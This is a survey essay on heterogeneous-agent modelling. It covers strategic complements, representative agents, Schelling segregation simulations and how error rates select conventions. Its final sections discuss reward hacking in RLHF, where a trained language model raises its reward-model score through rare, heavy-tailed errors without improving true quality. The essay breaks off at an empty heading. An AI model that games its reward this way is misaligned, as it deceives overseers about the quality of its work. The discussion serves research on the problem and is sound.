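Rioting is an example of strategic complements, actions that each person has more reason to take when more people take them. Driving on a particular road is an example of strategic substitutes, since a driver has less reason to use it when others do. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), Haltiwanger and Waldman compared the two cases in populations that mix sophisticated agents, who correctly anticipate what everyone will do, with naive agents, who don't. With substitutes, the sophisticated agents have a disproportionate influence on the outcome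 because they can offset the naive agents' mistakes. For example, if too many naive drivers choose the motorway, sophisticated ones take the side road. With complements, the naive agents have the disproportionate influence because the sophisticated agents do better by moving in the same direction as the naive ones. Haltiwanger and Waldman extended the second finding to macroeconomics in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989).

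A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that everyone initially chooses the action *c* + *bA*, where *A* is the population's average action and *b*, which is less than 1, measures how strongly people respond to it. A positive *b* means complements and a negative one means substitutes. Call the resulting average *A*₀. Now let a share *p* of the population choose *A*₀ + *d* whatever the others do, while everyone else goes on responding as before. If the average shifts by *S*, each of the others shifts by *bS*, so

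*S* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*bS*

and therefore

*S* = *pd* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*b*)

A minority of 20% shifts the average by 0.2*d* if nobody responds to the average (*b* = 0), by 0.56*d* at *b* = 0.8, and by only 0.12*d* at *b* = −0.8. The minority has more than four times as much influence at *b* = 0.8 as at *b* = −0.8, although the preferences are the same. This is a simple instance of the division that *Responders versus Non-responders* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1991) treats as a general kind of heterogeneity.

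As *b* approaches 1, the shift approaches *d*, no matter how small the minority is. For example, suppose four people each contribute $10 to a common fund in the first round, then match the previous round's average in every later round, while a fifth person never contributes. The average is $8 in the first round, $6.40 in the second and about $1 in the tenth. One selfish person in five eventually brings contributions almost to zero, even though the other four would have kept giving $10 indefinitely on their own.

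Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that the influence of a minority depends on the incentives its behaviour creates for the majority, and that this works in both directions. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome, and a minority who care about others can produce a cooperative one. To see how the second can happen, suppose two people decide in turn whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets 5. Let 40% of people return cooperation when they meet it, while the rest are selfish and never do so when moving second. A selfish person who moves first, without knowing the partner's type, expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates. At 30% the expected payoff is 0.9 and the same person defects. If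 both had to choose at the same moment, the selfish person would do better by defecting regardless of the percentage. A modeller who wants to know whether the share of cooperators matters therefore has to consider the order of moves as well. (Measured shares come up later, with the simulations of learning agents.)

In the linear formula, responses happen all at once, but in a real economy people must also forecast one another over time. Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, modeled an economy in which each producer's output rises with everyone else's. Some producers forecast the others' output with a simple rule of thumb. The rest know the whole structure of the economy, including that rule. When the complementarity between producers' outputs was strong enough, even a small minority of rule-of-thumb forecasters made changes in total output last longer than the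 minority's size or the underlying shocks would suggest, because the sophisticated producers had to take the minority's forecasts into account.

The strength of complementarity in practice is uncertain. Bomfim cites estimates from 0.1 to 0.49, along with some larger ones, and found hardly any evidence on the share of people who use rules of thumb. The model therefore shows that a minority can matter this much, and under what conditions it would, but it does not measure the effect in an actual economy.

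### What one representative agent can stand for

A representative agent can sometimes work even when people differ. In the minority example, a single agent can reproduce the average action exactly if the modeller gives it the population's average baseline and average responsiveness. At *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the average responsiveness is 0.64, because a fifth of the population does not respond at all. If the modeller mistakenly used the majority's 0.8, assuming that the minority responds like everyone else but wants *d* more at any given average, the predicted shift would be *pd*/(1 − *b*), which equals *d* instead of the correct 0.56*d*.

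Even the correct agent becomes outdated when the population changes. If the minority grows to 40%, the average shifts by 0.77*d*. An agent that kept its old responsiveness of 0.64 would put the shift at 1.11*d*, which is larger than the shift would be if the whole population had joined the minority.

Kirman makes a similar objection to macroeconomic models with one consumer. Such a consumer may match total behaviour before a policy change but not afterwards, because the policy affects people differently. For example, a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares binds only some of them, so the representative investor from before the rule cannot be used to predict how the market will behave under it. Kirman also cites Thomas Stoker's finding that a representative agent makes some sense when people base their decisions only on economy-wide variables, or when they all react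 equally to a small change in their circumstances. The minority example belongs to the first case, since everyone who responds is responding to the same average.

A representative agent that predicts behaviour perfectly can still be a poor guide to people's welfare. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative consumer prefers the first of two situations, while every person it represents prefers the second. The modeller infers the representative's preferences from total purchases, which do not show who gained and who lost.

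Kirman also complains that tests of one-consumer models are hard to interpret, because if the data contradict such a model, either its theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single consumer could be at fault. For instance, total consumption in the United States varies less than a standard theory of saving predicts for one consumer. But in a model by Richard Clarida, consumers who differ only in age each follow that theory, and together they produce the smooth total that looked like evidence against the theory.

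Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that a representative agent can fail in economies of many goods even when people are nearly alike. If everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, total demand can still behave so irregularly that the economy has several equilibria, some of them unstable. More variety among people can make demand smoother. If 100 people all value a good at $10, sales drop from 100 to zero as the price passes $10, but if their valuations are spread evenly between $5 and $15, sales decline gradually as the price rises. Kirman reports results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which enough dispersion of incomes or preferences gives an economy a unique and stable equilibrium, though even then no one person represents everyone in any meaningful sense.

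The riot behaves similarly. The curve of *F* can cross the diagonal more than once only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere. With 100 people and normally distributed thresholds, the slope never exceeds 1 once the standard deviation is above about 40, so no small change in the mean or the spread can cause a jump beyond that point. A modest spread can therefore make a result fragile, while a larger one can make it robust. A modeller who compares identical agents with only one varied population may draw the wrong conclusion about heterogeneity in general.

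Later theory has mostly supported Kirman's objection to exact representation. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when a population has a representative whose preferences have the same structure as those of its members. They found that this requires everyone's utility to be linear in what they receive, so that a tenth unit of something is worth as much to a person as the first. Utility must also be additively separable in any parameter that distinguishes people, such as their aversion to risk, and few models in economics meet these conditions.

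The best reply to Kirman is that the average may still be a good approximation. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith solved a model economy whose households differ in wealth and employment, and found that average wealth was almost enough to predict how prices would move. Most of the wealth in their model belonged to households that save a nearly constant fraction of any extra dollar, so total saving depended little on which of them received it. The fraction varied more among poorer households, but they held too little wealth to affect the total much. The approximation may fail for total spending, for example, if many households live from one pay cheque to the next.

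Many macroeconomists now model the whole distribution instead. The agents in these models usually have rational expectations, so to forecast prices they must forecast how the distribution of wealth across the population will change. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that this is unrealistic and that economists should replace the assumption. A modeller who drops the representative agent must therefore still decide how much the agents know about one another, and that choice may also affect the results.

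## Residential segregation models and the shape of preferences

Each agent in Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation looks at the homes around its own and moves if it dislikes the mix of neighbours. The agents know almost nothing about one another and make no forecasts. Schelling published a version on a line in 1969 and one on a board in 1971, and researchers have been changing the agents' preferences ever since. Deter and Sayama (2024), in *Behavioral and Topological Heterogeneities in Network Versions of Schelling's Segregation Model*, point out that the idea behind the model has mattered in American court decisions. Legal remedies for segregation often require evidence that laws or officials caused it, and Schelling's model suggests that private choices could be enough.

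### Coins on a board

Schelling's city is a grid of 13 by 16 squares with 138 inhabitants, as Bruch and Mare (2006) note in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*. The inhabitants, represented by dimes and pennies, belong to two groups of equal size. Each has up to eight neighbours, on the squares touching its own, and wants at least a certain share of them, the threshold, to belong to its own group. The threshold is a half in one version and "something more than one-third" in another, which Benenson and Hatna (2009) describe in *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics*. Anyone whose neighbourhood falls short moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold, until nobody wants to move. The two groups typically end up in large separate blocks, though everyone would be content in a mixed area.

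Each move changes the neighbourhood for others. Suppose a dime moves whenever fewer than half its neighbours are dimes, and it has four dimes and four pennies around it. If one of those four dimes leaves, three of the seven remaining neighbours are dimes, or 43%, so the first dime moves too. It settles where at least half the neighbours are already dimes, and adds one more dime to that area.

The process needs a moderately high threshold. In Benenson and Hatna's simulations, a 20% threshold leaves a pattern that looks random, while an 80% threshold produces separate blocks.

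Schelling's agents have mild preferences only in the sense that they don't require segregation. An agent that is satisfied when half its neighbors belong to its own group is equally satisfied when all of them do. An obvious test is to make the agents prefer mixed neighborhoods to segregated ones.

### People who want mixed neighbourhoods

Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, compared Schelling's preference with several under which agents like an even mix best. The two that matter most on a board are a tilted peak and a symmetric peak. With the tilted peak, utility falls steadily as an agent's own group grows beyond half, but the agent would still rather live entirely among its own group than be in the minority. With the symmetric peak, an agent likes a neighbourhood with 30% of its own group as much as one with 70%.

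At each step, one randomly chosen agent moves to the best square available. Each group fills 40% of the board and the rest is empty. Pancs and Vriend counted clusters (connected blocks of one group), so a count of two means complete segregation. The small-board figures are averages over 1,000 runs, and the large-board figures come from one run of 50 million steps per preference.

| Preference | Clusters, 5 × 5 board | Clusters, 100 × 100 board |
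|---|---|---|
| None (random placement) | 7.8 | just over 2,000 |
| Schelling's threshold of one half | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Tilted peak | 2.0 | 12 |
| Symmetric peak | 5.0 | about 1,700 |

With the tilted peak, people like an even mix best but would rather be in a large majority than a small minority. On the small board, 98% of runs with this preference ended in complete segregation, compared with 91% under Schelling's own preference. Evenly mixed squares soon run out, so people have to take their second choice, and those choices separate the groups. With a symmetric peak, second choices aren't biased toward being in the majority, and the large board ends up looking much like a random one.

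Pancs and Vriend also varied the order of moves, the edges of the board and whether satisfied agents stay put. None of these changes affected the pattern, but switching to Schelling's line did. On that line, an agent can insert itself between any two others and leaves no empty place behind. They proved that complete segregation is the only long-run outcome on a line closed into a ring with groups of equal size, even with the symmetric peak.

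The proof depends on the border between two blocks. An agent that counts four neighbours on each side has four from each group at a border, which is the mix it prefers most. Every mover therefore goes to a border, pushes another agent away from it, and leaves the blocks intact. With ten agents in each group, alternating them around the ring would give everyone an even mix, but the process ends with only four agents that have one. The process can also be very slow. With 100 agents in each group, one run under Schelling's preference segregated completely within 25,000 steps, whereas one with peaked preferences still had six clusters after 50 million.

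Results on the ring and the board differ because of the rule for moving. When Pancs and Vriend put the agents on a ring of 25 fixed squares, five of them empty, preferences with a symmetric peak no longer produced segregation. In 2003 they wrote that a strict preference for integration "will" lead to segregation. The abstract of the published *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* uses "may", which fits their results better.

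Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, went further and simulated people who want to be in the minority. They placed 498 agents of three types on a grid of 35 by 35 cells whose opposite edges join. An agent is satisfied if its own type makes up less than a third of the agents it can see, and otherwise moves in a random direction. They ran the model 100 times at each of several viewing distances. When agents saw fewer than about 4.5 cells in each direction, only tiny, temporary clusters formed. At greater distances the clusters grew, but they disappeared again once agents could see the whole grid. Nearby agents of the same type see nearly the same area, so they judge it alike and tend to move alike.

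Muldoon and colleagues wrote that every Schelling-like model they knew of produced segregation, and they cited Pancs and Vriend as an example. But Pancs and Vriend's paper contains an exception for symmetric peaked preferences on a board. Bruch and Mare, whom Muldoon and colleagues also cited, had reported a much larger exception.

### A step or a slope

Schelling's threshold is a step. Someone who wants at least half their neighbours to be of their own group sees no difference between 10% and 40%, or between 60% and 90%. Bruch and Mare asked whether the result depends on that. They compared several preferences, and the dispute that followed was mainly about two of them. For a neighbourhood where a share *q* of the residents belong to the person's own group, the utilities are:

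- threshold: *u* = *βX* + *ε*, where *X* is 1 if *q* is at least one half and 0 otherwise;
- linear: *u* = *βq* + *ε*.

The random error *ε* stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as air quality or distance to the beach, and for differences between people that the model leaves out. With the usual assumption about its distribution, people choose by the logit choice rule. The spread of the error is fixed, so *β* measures how much the racial mix matters relative to everything else.

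The same *β* gives different choice probabilities under the two formulas. At *β* = 1, a person choosing between neighbourhoods with 40% and 60% of their own group picks the 60% neighbourhood 73% of the time under the threshold formula but only 55% of the time under the linear one. If the choice is between 60% and 80%, the person is indifferent under the threshold formula but still picks the higher share 55% of the time under the linear one.

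In 2006 Bruch and Mare simulated a city with 250,000 homes, 15% of them vacant, and equal numbers of black and white residents who each looked at the 24 nearest homes. They reported that high segregation occurred only when residents' preferences changed sharply at a threshold. Survey respondents who judged descriptions of neighbourhoods reacted gradually to the racial mix. Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain the segregation of American cities.

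They attributed the difference to what happens after a chance move. If a few white households happen to move into a black neighbourhood, the neighbourhood becomes slightly more attractive to other white households with linear preferences, so more follow and the city drifts towards integration. With threshold preferences, a few arrivals matter only if they bring the white share to one half.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, simulated a city under the same conditions with values of *β* from 0 to 55 and got a different result. They measured segregation by the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of one group that would have to move for every district to match the city's overall mix. With linear preferences, *β* = 1 was the only value above zero at which the index stayed low (below 0.16). Above *β* = 5, the linear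 city was more segregated than the threshold city. Preferences estimated from survey data also produced segregation.

A city with just two neighbourhoods of equal size shows how the strength and the form of preferences interact. Suppose that white and black households, equal in number, choose between the two again and again by the logit rule. Let *D* be the index of dissimilarity. If white households make up 70% of one neighbourhood and 30% of the other, *D* is 0.4. The difference in utility between the neighbourhoods is *β* under the threshold formula, whenever the two differ at all, and *βD* under the linear one. The next value of *D* is therefore

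threshold: tanh(*β*/2)  linear: tanh(*βD*/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1. At *β* = 1 the threshold city settles at 0.46. The linear city, even if it starts completely segregated, goes from 1 to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11, and on towards zero. This is the drift that Bruch and Mare described. But tanh(*x*) is always less than *x* when *x* is positive, so the linear city can stay segregated only if *β* is greater than 2. At *β* = 3 it settles at 0.86, against 0.91 for the threshold city, and at *β* = 5 both are at about 0.99. The form of the preference decides the outcome when preferences are weak and hardly matters when they are strong.

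### What the correction changed

While preparing their software for public release, Bruch and Mare found an error in their code. In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), they said that their original findings for different values of *β* were wrong and published corrected simulations. They conceded that smooth preferences do produce segregation if *β* is high enough, and that the preferences people in Detroit expressed in a 1992 survey do too. With the second concession, they gave up the main practical conclusion of their 2006 paper.

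They still maintained that the form of preferences matters, for three reasons. First, in a nearly integrated city, the racial mix affects choices more under a threshold preference than under a linear one. With ten neighbourhoods, half with 45% of a person's own group and half with 55%, the variance in utility due to the racial mix at *β* = 1 is 0.278 under the threshold formula and 0.003 under the linear one, while the variance of the random error is the same in both. Second, chance moves build on one another under a linear preference, at least when *β* is low. Third, the two forms produce segregation at different speeds when *β* is high. Someone with a linear preference who lives in an area with 60% of their own group still prefers one with 80%, so even satisfied residents add to segregation. Under a threshold preference, only people in a local minority do.

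The difference in speed also counts against one claim by Van de Rijt and colleagues, that strong linear preferences produce more segregation than thresholds. Bruch and Mare have the better case on this point. Van de Rijt and colleagues stopped their runs after a million steps, while Bruch and Mare continued for many millions more at *β* = 55. The linear city reached its maximum segregation after about three million steps, and the threshold city gradually caught up. The two-neighbourhood equations also support Bruch and Mare, since the linear value of *D* can approach the threshold value but never exceed it.

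The two sides also disagreed about people who want diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave both groups a preference that rises from 0 when none of a person's neighbors belong to their own group to 1 at an even mix, then falls to ¼ when all of them do. With *β* high enough, the city segregated. When they replaced the slopes with a threshold preference, under which any share from a quarter to three quarters was equally good, the city stayed integrated. Thresholds had prevented segregation, the reverse of the 2006 claim, and van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that Schelling had, if anything, understated the tendency to segregate.

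Bruch and Mare replied that the sharp peak was unrealistic. Black respondents in Detroit liked mixed areas but were fairly indifferent between many mixes, and at least 85% of them were willing to live in neighbourhoods from 29% to 86% white. When both groups in the simulation had these preferences, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1. When both had the preferences of white respondents, who favoured whiter areas throughout, the index was very high. It was also high when each group had its own preferences.

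These results are compatible. A wide range of acceptable mixes protects integration because a neighbourhood can gain or lose a few households without anyone wanting to leave. A preference that peaks sharply at one mix doesn't protect it, and if the preference is also tilted towards one's own group, people who don't get their ideal mix separate. Van de Rijt and colleagues report that their result breaks down as the value of living entirely among one's own group falls from ¼ towards zero, which makes the peak symmetric. Pancs and Vriend had found the same condition on their board, without any random error in people's choices.

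### Different tolerances in one city

In most of these simulations, everyone in a group has the same preference. If preferences vary within a group, a neighbourhood could either segregate or stay mixed. Suppose a block of 100 homes has 80 residents from group A and 20 from group B, and every A tolerates up to 25% Bs, so nobody leaves. Now spread the As' tolerance evenly between 0 and 50%, which keeps the mean at 25%. The 32 As who tolerate less than 20% leave. If Bs take all their homes, the block becomes 52% B, which is more than any A tolerates, and the remaining As leave too. If more tolerant As from elsewhere take the homes instead, the block stays as mixed as before. The outcome depends on who fills the vacancies, which cannot be predicted from the distribution of tolerance in one block.

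Xie and Zhou (2012), in *Modeling individual-level heterogeneity in racial residential segregation*, took existing survey answers about desired neighbourhoods as evidence that white residents differ widely in their tolerance of black neighbours. When they included these differences in a simulated city, they found less long-run segregation than with uniform tolerance. A likely reason is that tolerant people move into the mixed areas that intolerant people leave.

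Deter and Sayama used the same tolerance levels, where tolerance is the largest share of neighbours from the other group that a person accepts:

| Tolerance | Share of people |
|---|---|
| below 7% | 10.5% |
| 7% to 21% | 18.1% |
| 21% to 36% | 26.7% |
| 36% to 57% | 13.9% |
| 57% or more | 26.6% |

The remaining 4% gave answers that did not fit a single tolerance level. The model has them choose homes by a logit rule that favours areas where about 36% of the neighbours are from the other group. For comparison, Deter and Sayama simulated a population in which everyone has the average tolerance, 39.62%. The two populations differ in how tolerant they are in practice, despite having the same average, because most homes in the basic version have four neighbours. With a tolerance of 39.62%, everyone accepts one neighbour in four from the other group, but nobody accepts two. In the varied population,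 only about 60% accept one, but about 31% accept two and 15% accept three. Part of the difference in outcomes may therefore come from the size of the neighbourhood rather than from heterogeneity itself.

They also varied who counts as a neighbour. They started with a 32 by 32 grid with about 15% of homes vacant, then chose up to 128 places at random and linked all the homes around each place to one another. This raised the average number of neighbours from 3.9 to 14.7 and made the number vary greatly between homes. They ran each of ten combinations of network and tolerance 100 times, and measured segregation by how much more often links between neighbours connected people of the same group than would happen by chance.

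Varied tolerance reduced segregation on every network, while varied networks with uniform tolerance increased it. When both varied, segregation fell as the network became more uneven and was lowest with the varied population and all 128 dense clusters.

When one group made up 30% of the population instead of half, uniform tolerance reduced segregation more than varied tolerance did, because members of the minority were stuck among neighbours they did not want, with no acceptable vacancy to move to. With 30% of homes vacant, varied tolerance still reduced segregation, but dense clusters helped less because intolerant people could avoid them. Deter and Sayama applied Xie and Zhou's estimates of white residents' tolerance of black neighbours to both groups, although the Detroit survey found that black respondents had quite different preferences.

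As segregation by group fell, people sorted by tolerance. Tolerant people ended up in the dense clusters and intolerant people in the sparse areas, which Deter and Sayama compare to the divide between city and countryside. In *A Schelling model with adaptive tolerance*, Urselmans and Phelps (2018) also found that people with similar tolerance formed communities, but in their model people's tolerance responds to their surroundings.

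A city can also be partly segregated and partly mixed. Benenson and Hatna found that when one group was larger than the other, part of the majority lived apart and the rest stayed mixed with the minority, over a wide range of thresholds. Everyone in this model had the same threshold, so the pattern came from the sizes of the groups. Seeing the same pattern in a real city is therefore not enough to infer that residents differ in tolerance. In later work, Hatna and Benenson obtained mixed and segregated areas side by side by giving some agents low thresholds and others high ones.

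In school choice, distance also matters. A preference for nearby schools may keep intolerant parents from leaving a mixed school, but it may also keep tolerant parents in a segregated district from sending their children to a mixed one. Greater tolerance among parents could therefore have quite different effects in integrated and segregated cities.

### Which claim survived

The version of Schelling's claim that has survived is that people who choose homes by the mix of their neighbours can produce far more segregation than any of them wants, even if none of them dislikes the other group. This holds whether their satisfaction changes abruptly at a threshold or gradually with the mix. It also holds when people like an even mix best but would rather be in the majority than the minority, and in some settings even when they want to be in the minority.

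The stronger claim, that mild preferences about neighbours are enough to segregate a city, does not hold in general. It fails in simulations on a board when people are as willing to be in a minority as in a majority, when they are content with a wide range of mixes, and when their preferences are smooth and weak compared with everything else they want from a home. Bruch and Mare's original alternative, that high segregation requires thresholds, also failed. Variation in tolerance usually reduced segregation in these simulations, but the results with a 30% minority show that it does not always do so.

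## How the assumed random error changes results

In the housing models, the strength of preferences relative to random error, measured by *β*, affected whether a city segregated, but the error always had the same form. In other models, changing the form of the error can reverse the result, even when errors are very rare and preferences stay fixed. Showing that a result holds under one form of error therefore doesn't show that it holds under others.

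### Three places where errors enter

Suppose again that an assistant sets the volume for people who share a room. If they vote, someone who wants the lower setting may press the wrong button. This is an error in choosing, and the logit rule describes one version of it. If the assistant asks people for their ideal settings, someone whose ideal is 5 may say 6, which is an error in reporting. Or the assistant may ask nobody, score each setting by how rarely people reach for the dial, and pick the one with the best score. The score is a stand-in for people's preferences, and any difference between the two is an error in the stand-in.

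Errors of the same size can be harmless or serious, depending on how the model uses them. Suppose 100 people report their ideals with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The errors mostly cancel in the mean of the reports, leaving a standard deviation of 0.2. Now suppose 100 equally good options have scores with the same errors, and the assistant picks the option with the highest score. That score overstates the option's value by about 5 on average, because the highest score goes to the option with the largest error in its favour.

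Errors in reported preferences can also carry over into a scoring model trained on them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained scoring models on preference labels and used another model to represent people's true preferences. Choosing outputs by the learned score sometimes lowered their true quality, even when the labels were clean. The problem was worse when 25% of the labels were noisy, and when there was less training data.

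### How rare mistakes choose between conventions

In a simple example, everyone in a population chooses A or B and then meets everyone else. Two people who both chose A get a payoff of 3 each, two who both chose B get 2 each, and two who chose differently get 0. If a share *q* of the population plays A, then A averages 3*q* and B averages 2(1 − *q*), so A is better when *q* is above 40%. If everyone picks the best reply to the previous period's choices and never makes a mistake, the starting share determines which convention prevails. A population that starts above 40% moves to A and stays there, and one that starts below 40% moves to B.

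Kandori, Mailath and Rob added a small probability *ε* that a player makes a mistake in any period in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). Peyton Young used the same idea that year in *The Evolution of Conventions*. Enough simultaneous mistakes can push the population out of either convention, so it moves between them forever. The share of time it spends in each no longer depends on where it started.

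Leaving B takes mistakes by 40% of players, and leaving A takes 60%. With *N* players, and ignoring constant factors, the probabilities per period are

leaving B: *ε*^(0.4*N*)  leaving A: *ε*^(0.6*N*)

As *ε* shrinks, the second probability falls much faster than the first, so the population spends nearly all its time in A. With ten players and an error rate of 1%, four simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 500,000 periods and six about once in five billion. If we ignore what happens at exact ties, the population stays in A about 10,000 times as long as in B.

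Kandori and his co-authors proved that in symmetric games with two actions and two conventions, the population selects the risk-dominant convention. Its action does better against a population split evenly between the two actions.

The long run can be very long. With 100 players and the same error rate, the probability of 40 simultaneous mistakes is about 10⁻⁵² per period. If the population started in B, it would stay there for as long as anyone could observe it, so its history would predict its state better than the theorem would.

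### Error rates that differ between conventions

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped the assumption that mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is doing. In the example, suppose the payoffs stay the same and the error rate is still *ε* when A prevails, but falls to *ε*² when B does. The probability of leaving A is still about *ε*^(0.6*N*), but the probability of leaving B is now (*ε*²)^(0.4*N*), or *ε*^(0.8*N*). B is now harder to leave than A, so the population spends nearly all its time there. With ten players and error rates of 1% and 0.01%, it stays in B about 10,000 times as long as in A.

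More generally, an error rate of *ε*^*a* in B reverses the selection when 0.4*a* > 0.6, that is, when *a* > 3/2. When *a* is exactly 3/2, the outcome depends on constant factors. With ten players and an error rate of *cε*^(3/2) in B, the ratio of time in A to time in B is *c*⁴, so the population spends 70% of its time in A when *c* = 1.24.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem extends this to any finite model of the kind. For any long-run prediction that the model allows without mistakes, such as a 70–30 split between two conventions, some set of arbitrarily small error rates brings the model's long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to that prediction. The theorem requires only that mistakes make it possible to get from any state to any other eventually, that their effect vanish smoothly as the error rates go to zero, and that the chance of leaving a state depend only on the error rate in that state.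 The proof fixes the total of the error rates at a small amount, varies how that total is divided among the conventions, and shows that the resulting long-run distributions leave no gaps.

The reversal happens only if the error rates shrink at different speeds. If the rate in B is always a tenth of the rate in A, then A still wins in the limit. But realistic error rates may be far from the limit. With ten players and rates of 1% in A and 0.1% in B, leaving either convention is about equally likely, since 0.01⁶ and 0.001⁴ are both 10⁻¹². A regains its advantage of 10,000 to one only when the rates fall to 0.01% and 0.001%. A modeller who has some idea of the actual error rates should calculate the outcome at those rates rather than rely on the limit.

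### When people make fewer mistakes

Bergin and Lipman did not claim to know the right error rates, but argued that modellers need a theory of why mistakes happen. They illustrated the need for one with a different game. Two players who both choose option 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose option 2 get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. With equal error rates, the population settles on option 2, although everyone would get more on option 1. But many modellers interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who already get 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. If experiments are rare enough when everyone plays 1, the population settles on 1 instead. In a large population, this again requires an exponent above 3/2.

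van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, replied with a theory of mistakes in which players choose their own error rates. Avoiding mistakes takes effort, and players weigh that effort against what a mistake would cost them. This makes mistakes rarer in the risk-dominant convention, so the original selection returns. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the cost of effort is not essential to this result, which follows from players' attention to what they would lose.

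The payoffs explain why. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who departs from convention 1 drops from 8 to 4, while one who departs from convention 2 drops from 6 to 0. The loss from a mistake is therefore larger in convention 2, which equal error rates already favoured. The same is true of A in the first game, where the loss is 3 in A and 2 in B. In any symmetric game of this type, the share of players who must err to end a convention is the loss from a mistake there divided by the sum of the losses in the two conventions. That share is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, for A and 6/(6 + 4), also 60%, for convention 2. If people err less when they would lose more, the convention that was already harder to leave becomes even harder to leave. Under the logit rule with a large *β*, the error rates in the first game are about exp(−3*β*) in A and exp(−2*β*) in B. If the rate in A is *ε*, the rate in B is then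 about *ε*^(2/3), and a reversal would need an exponent above 3/2.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people make fewer mistakes when they are doing well or when they would lose more by making one. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax tested this in a laboratory study of coordination in networks, published in 2016. About 96% of decisions were best replies to what others had just done, and departures from best replies were rarer when they meant a larger loss, which supports van Damme and Weibull. But the rate of departures also varied with people's earlier payoffs, in a way that suggested trial and error. So the kind of experimentation Bergin and Lipman had in mind seems to happen too, and the size of the loss alone doesn't determine the error rates.

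The selection also depends less on the assumed errors when people interact only with their neighbours. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that for any given pattern of error rates in such games, the risk-dominant convention wins once the population is large enough. If the *N* players of the first game are on a ring and each plays with the two people beside them, someone with one neighbour on each option gets 3 from A and 2 from B, and so picks A. Two adjacent mistakes are then enough to start A spreading around the whole ring, however large it is. Ending A takes *N* mistakes, because anyone with even one neighbour on A prefers A. With error rates of *ε* in A and *ε*² in B, which selected B when everyone met everyone, the population leaves B with probability about *ε*⁴ and A with probability about *ε*^*N*, so A wins on any ring of more than four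 people.

### Errors in a score that stands in for preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from a language model, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The score only estimates true utility, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses as the estimated reward plus an error term.

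To limit the damage from such errors, developers usually penalize the language model for departing from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The training maximizes

average score − *λ* × KL

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the trained model's outputs of log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability of an output under the trained model and *p*₀ is its probability under the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty protects true utility. They found that the answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

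With a light tail, errors become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger. A normally distributed error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 cases and six about once in a billion. With a heavy tail, large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, errors above 3 occur once in 27 cases and errors above 6 once in 216. Heights have a light tail, so if two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes have a heavy tail, so if two people's fortunes add up to $10 billion, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

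Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a trained model can raise its average score without limit while keeping KL arbitrarily close to zero. The trained model behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but, on rare occasions, produces an output with an enormous score. For example, if the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, a model that draws 1% of its outputs from those scoring above 1,000 raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL of only about 0.15. Drawing one output in 100,000 from those scoring above a million also raises the average by at least 10, with a KL of about 0.0003. If the scores were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would have a KL of about 5,000.

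When true utility is light-tailed, a model with a KL near zero can't improve it much. The enormous average score therefore comes from error, and the outputs are on average no better than before. The paper's title names this outcome after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Suppose utility and error are normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. The best model under the penalty then gains (*a* + *c*)/*λ* in utility and (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)/*λ* in score. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, a fifth of the gain in score is a gain in utility.

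Whether the error is independent of true utility matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and modelled optimization as keeping only the highest scores. They found the same ratio, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), and showed that true utility still rises if it varies more than the error does, but can fall otherwise. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers utility by a quarter of a point, although nothing in the example has a heavy tail. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low utility, and optimization drives utility to its minimum. Utility falls faster in that case when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always worse.

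### Which case holds in trained reward models

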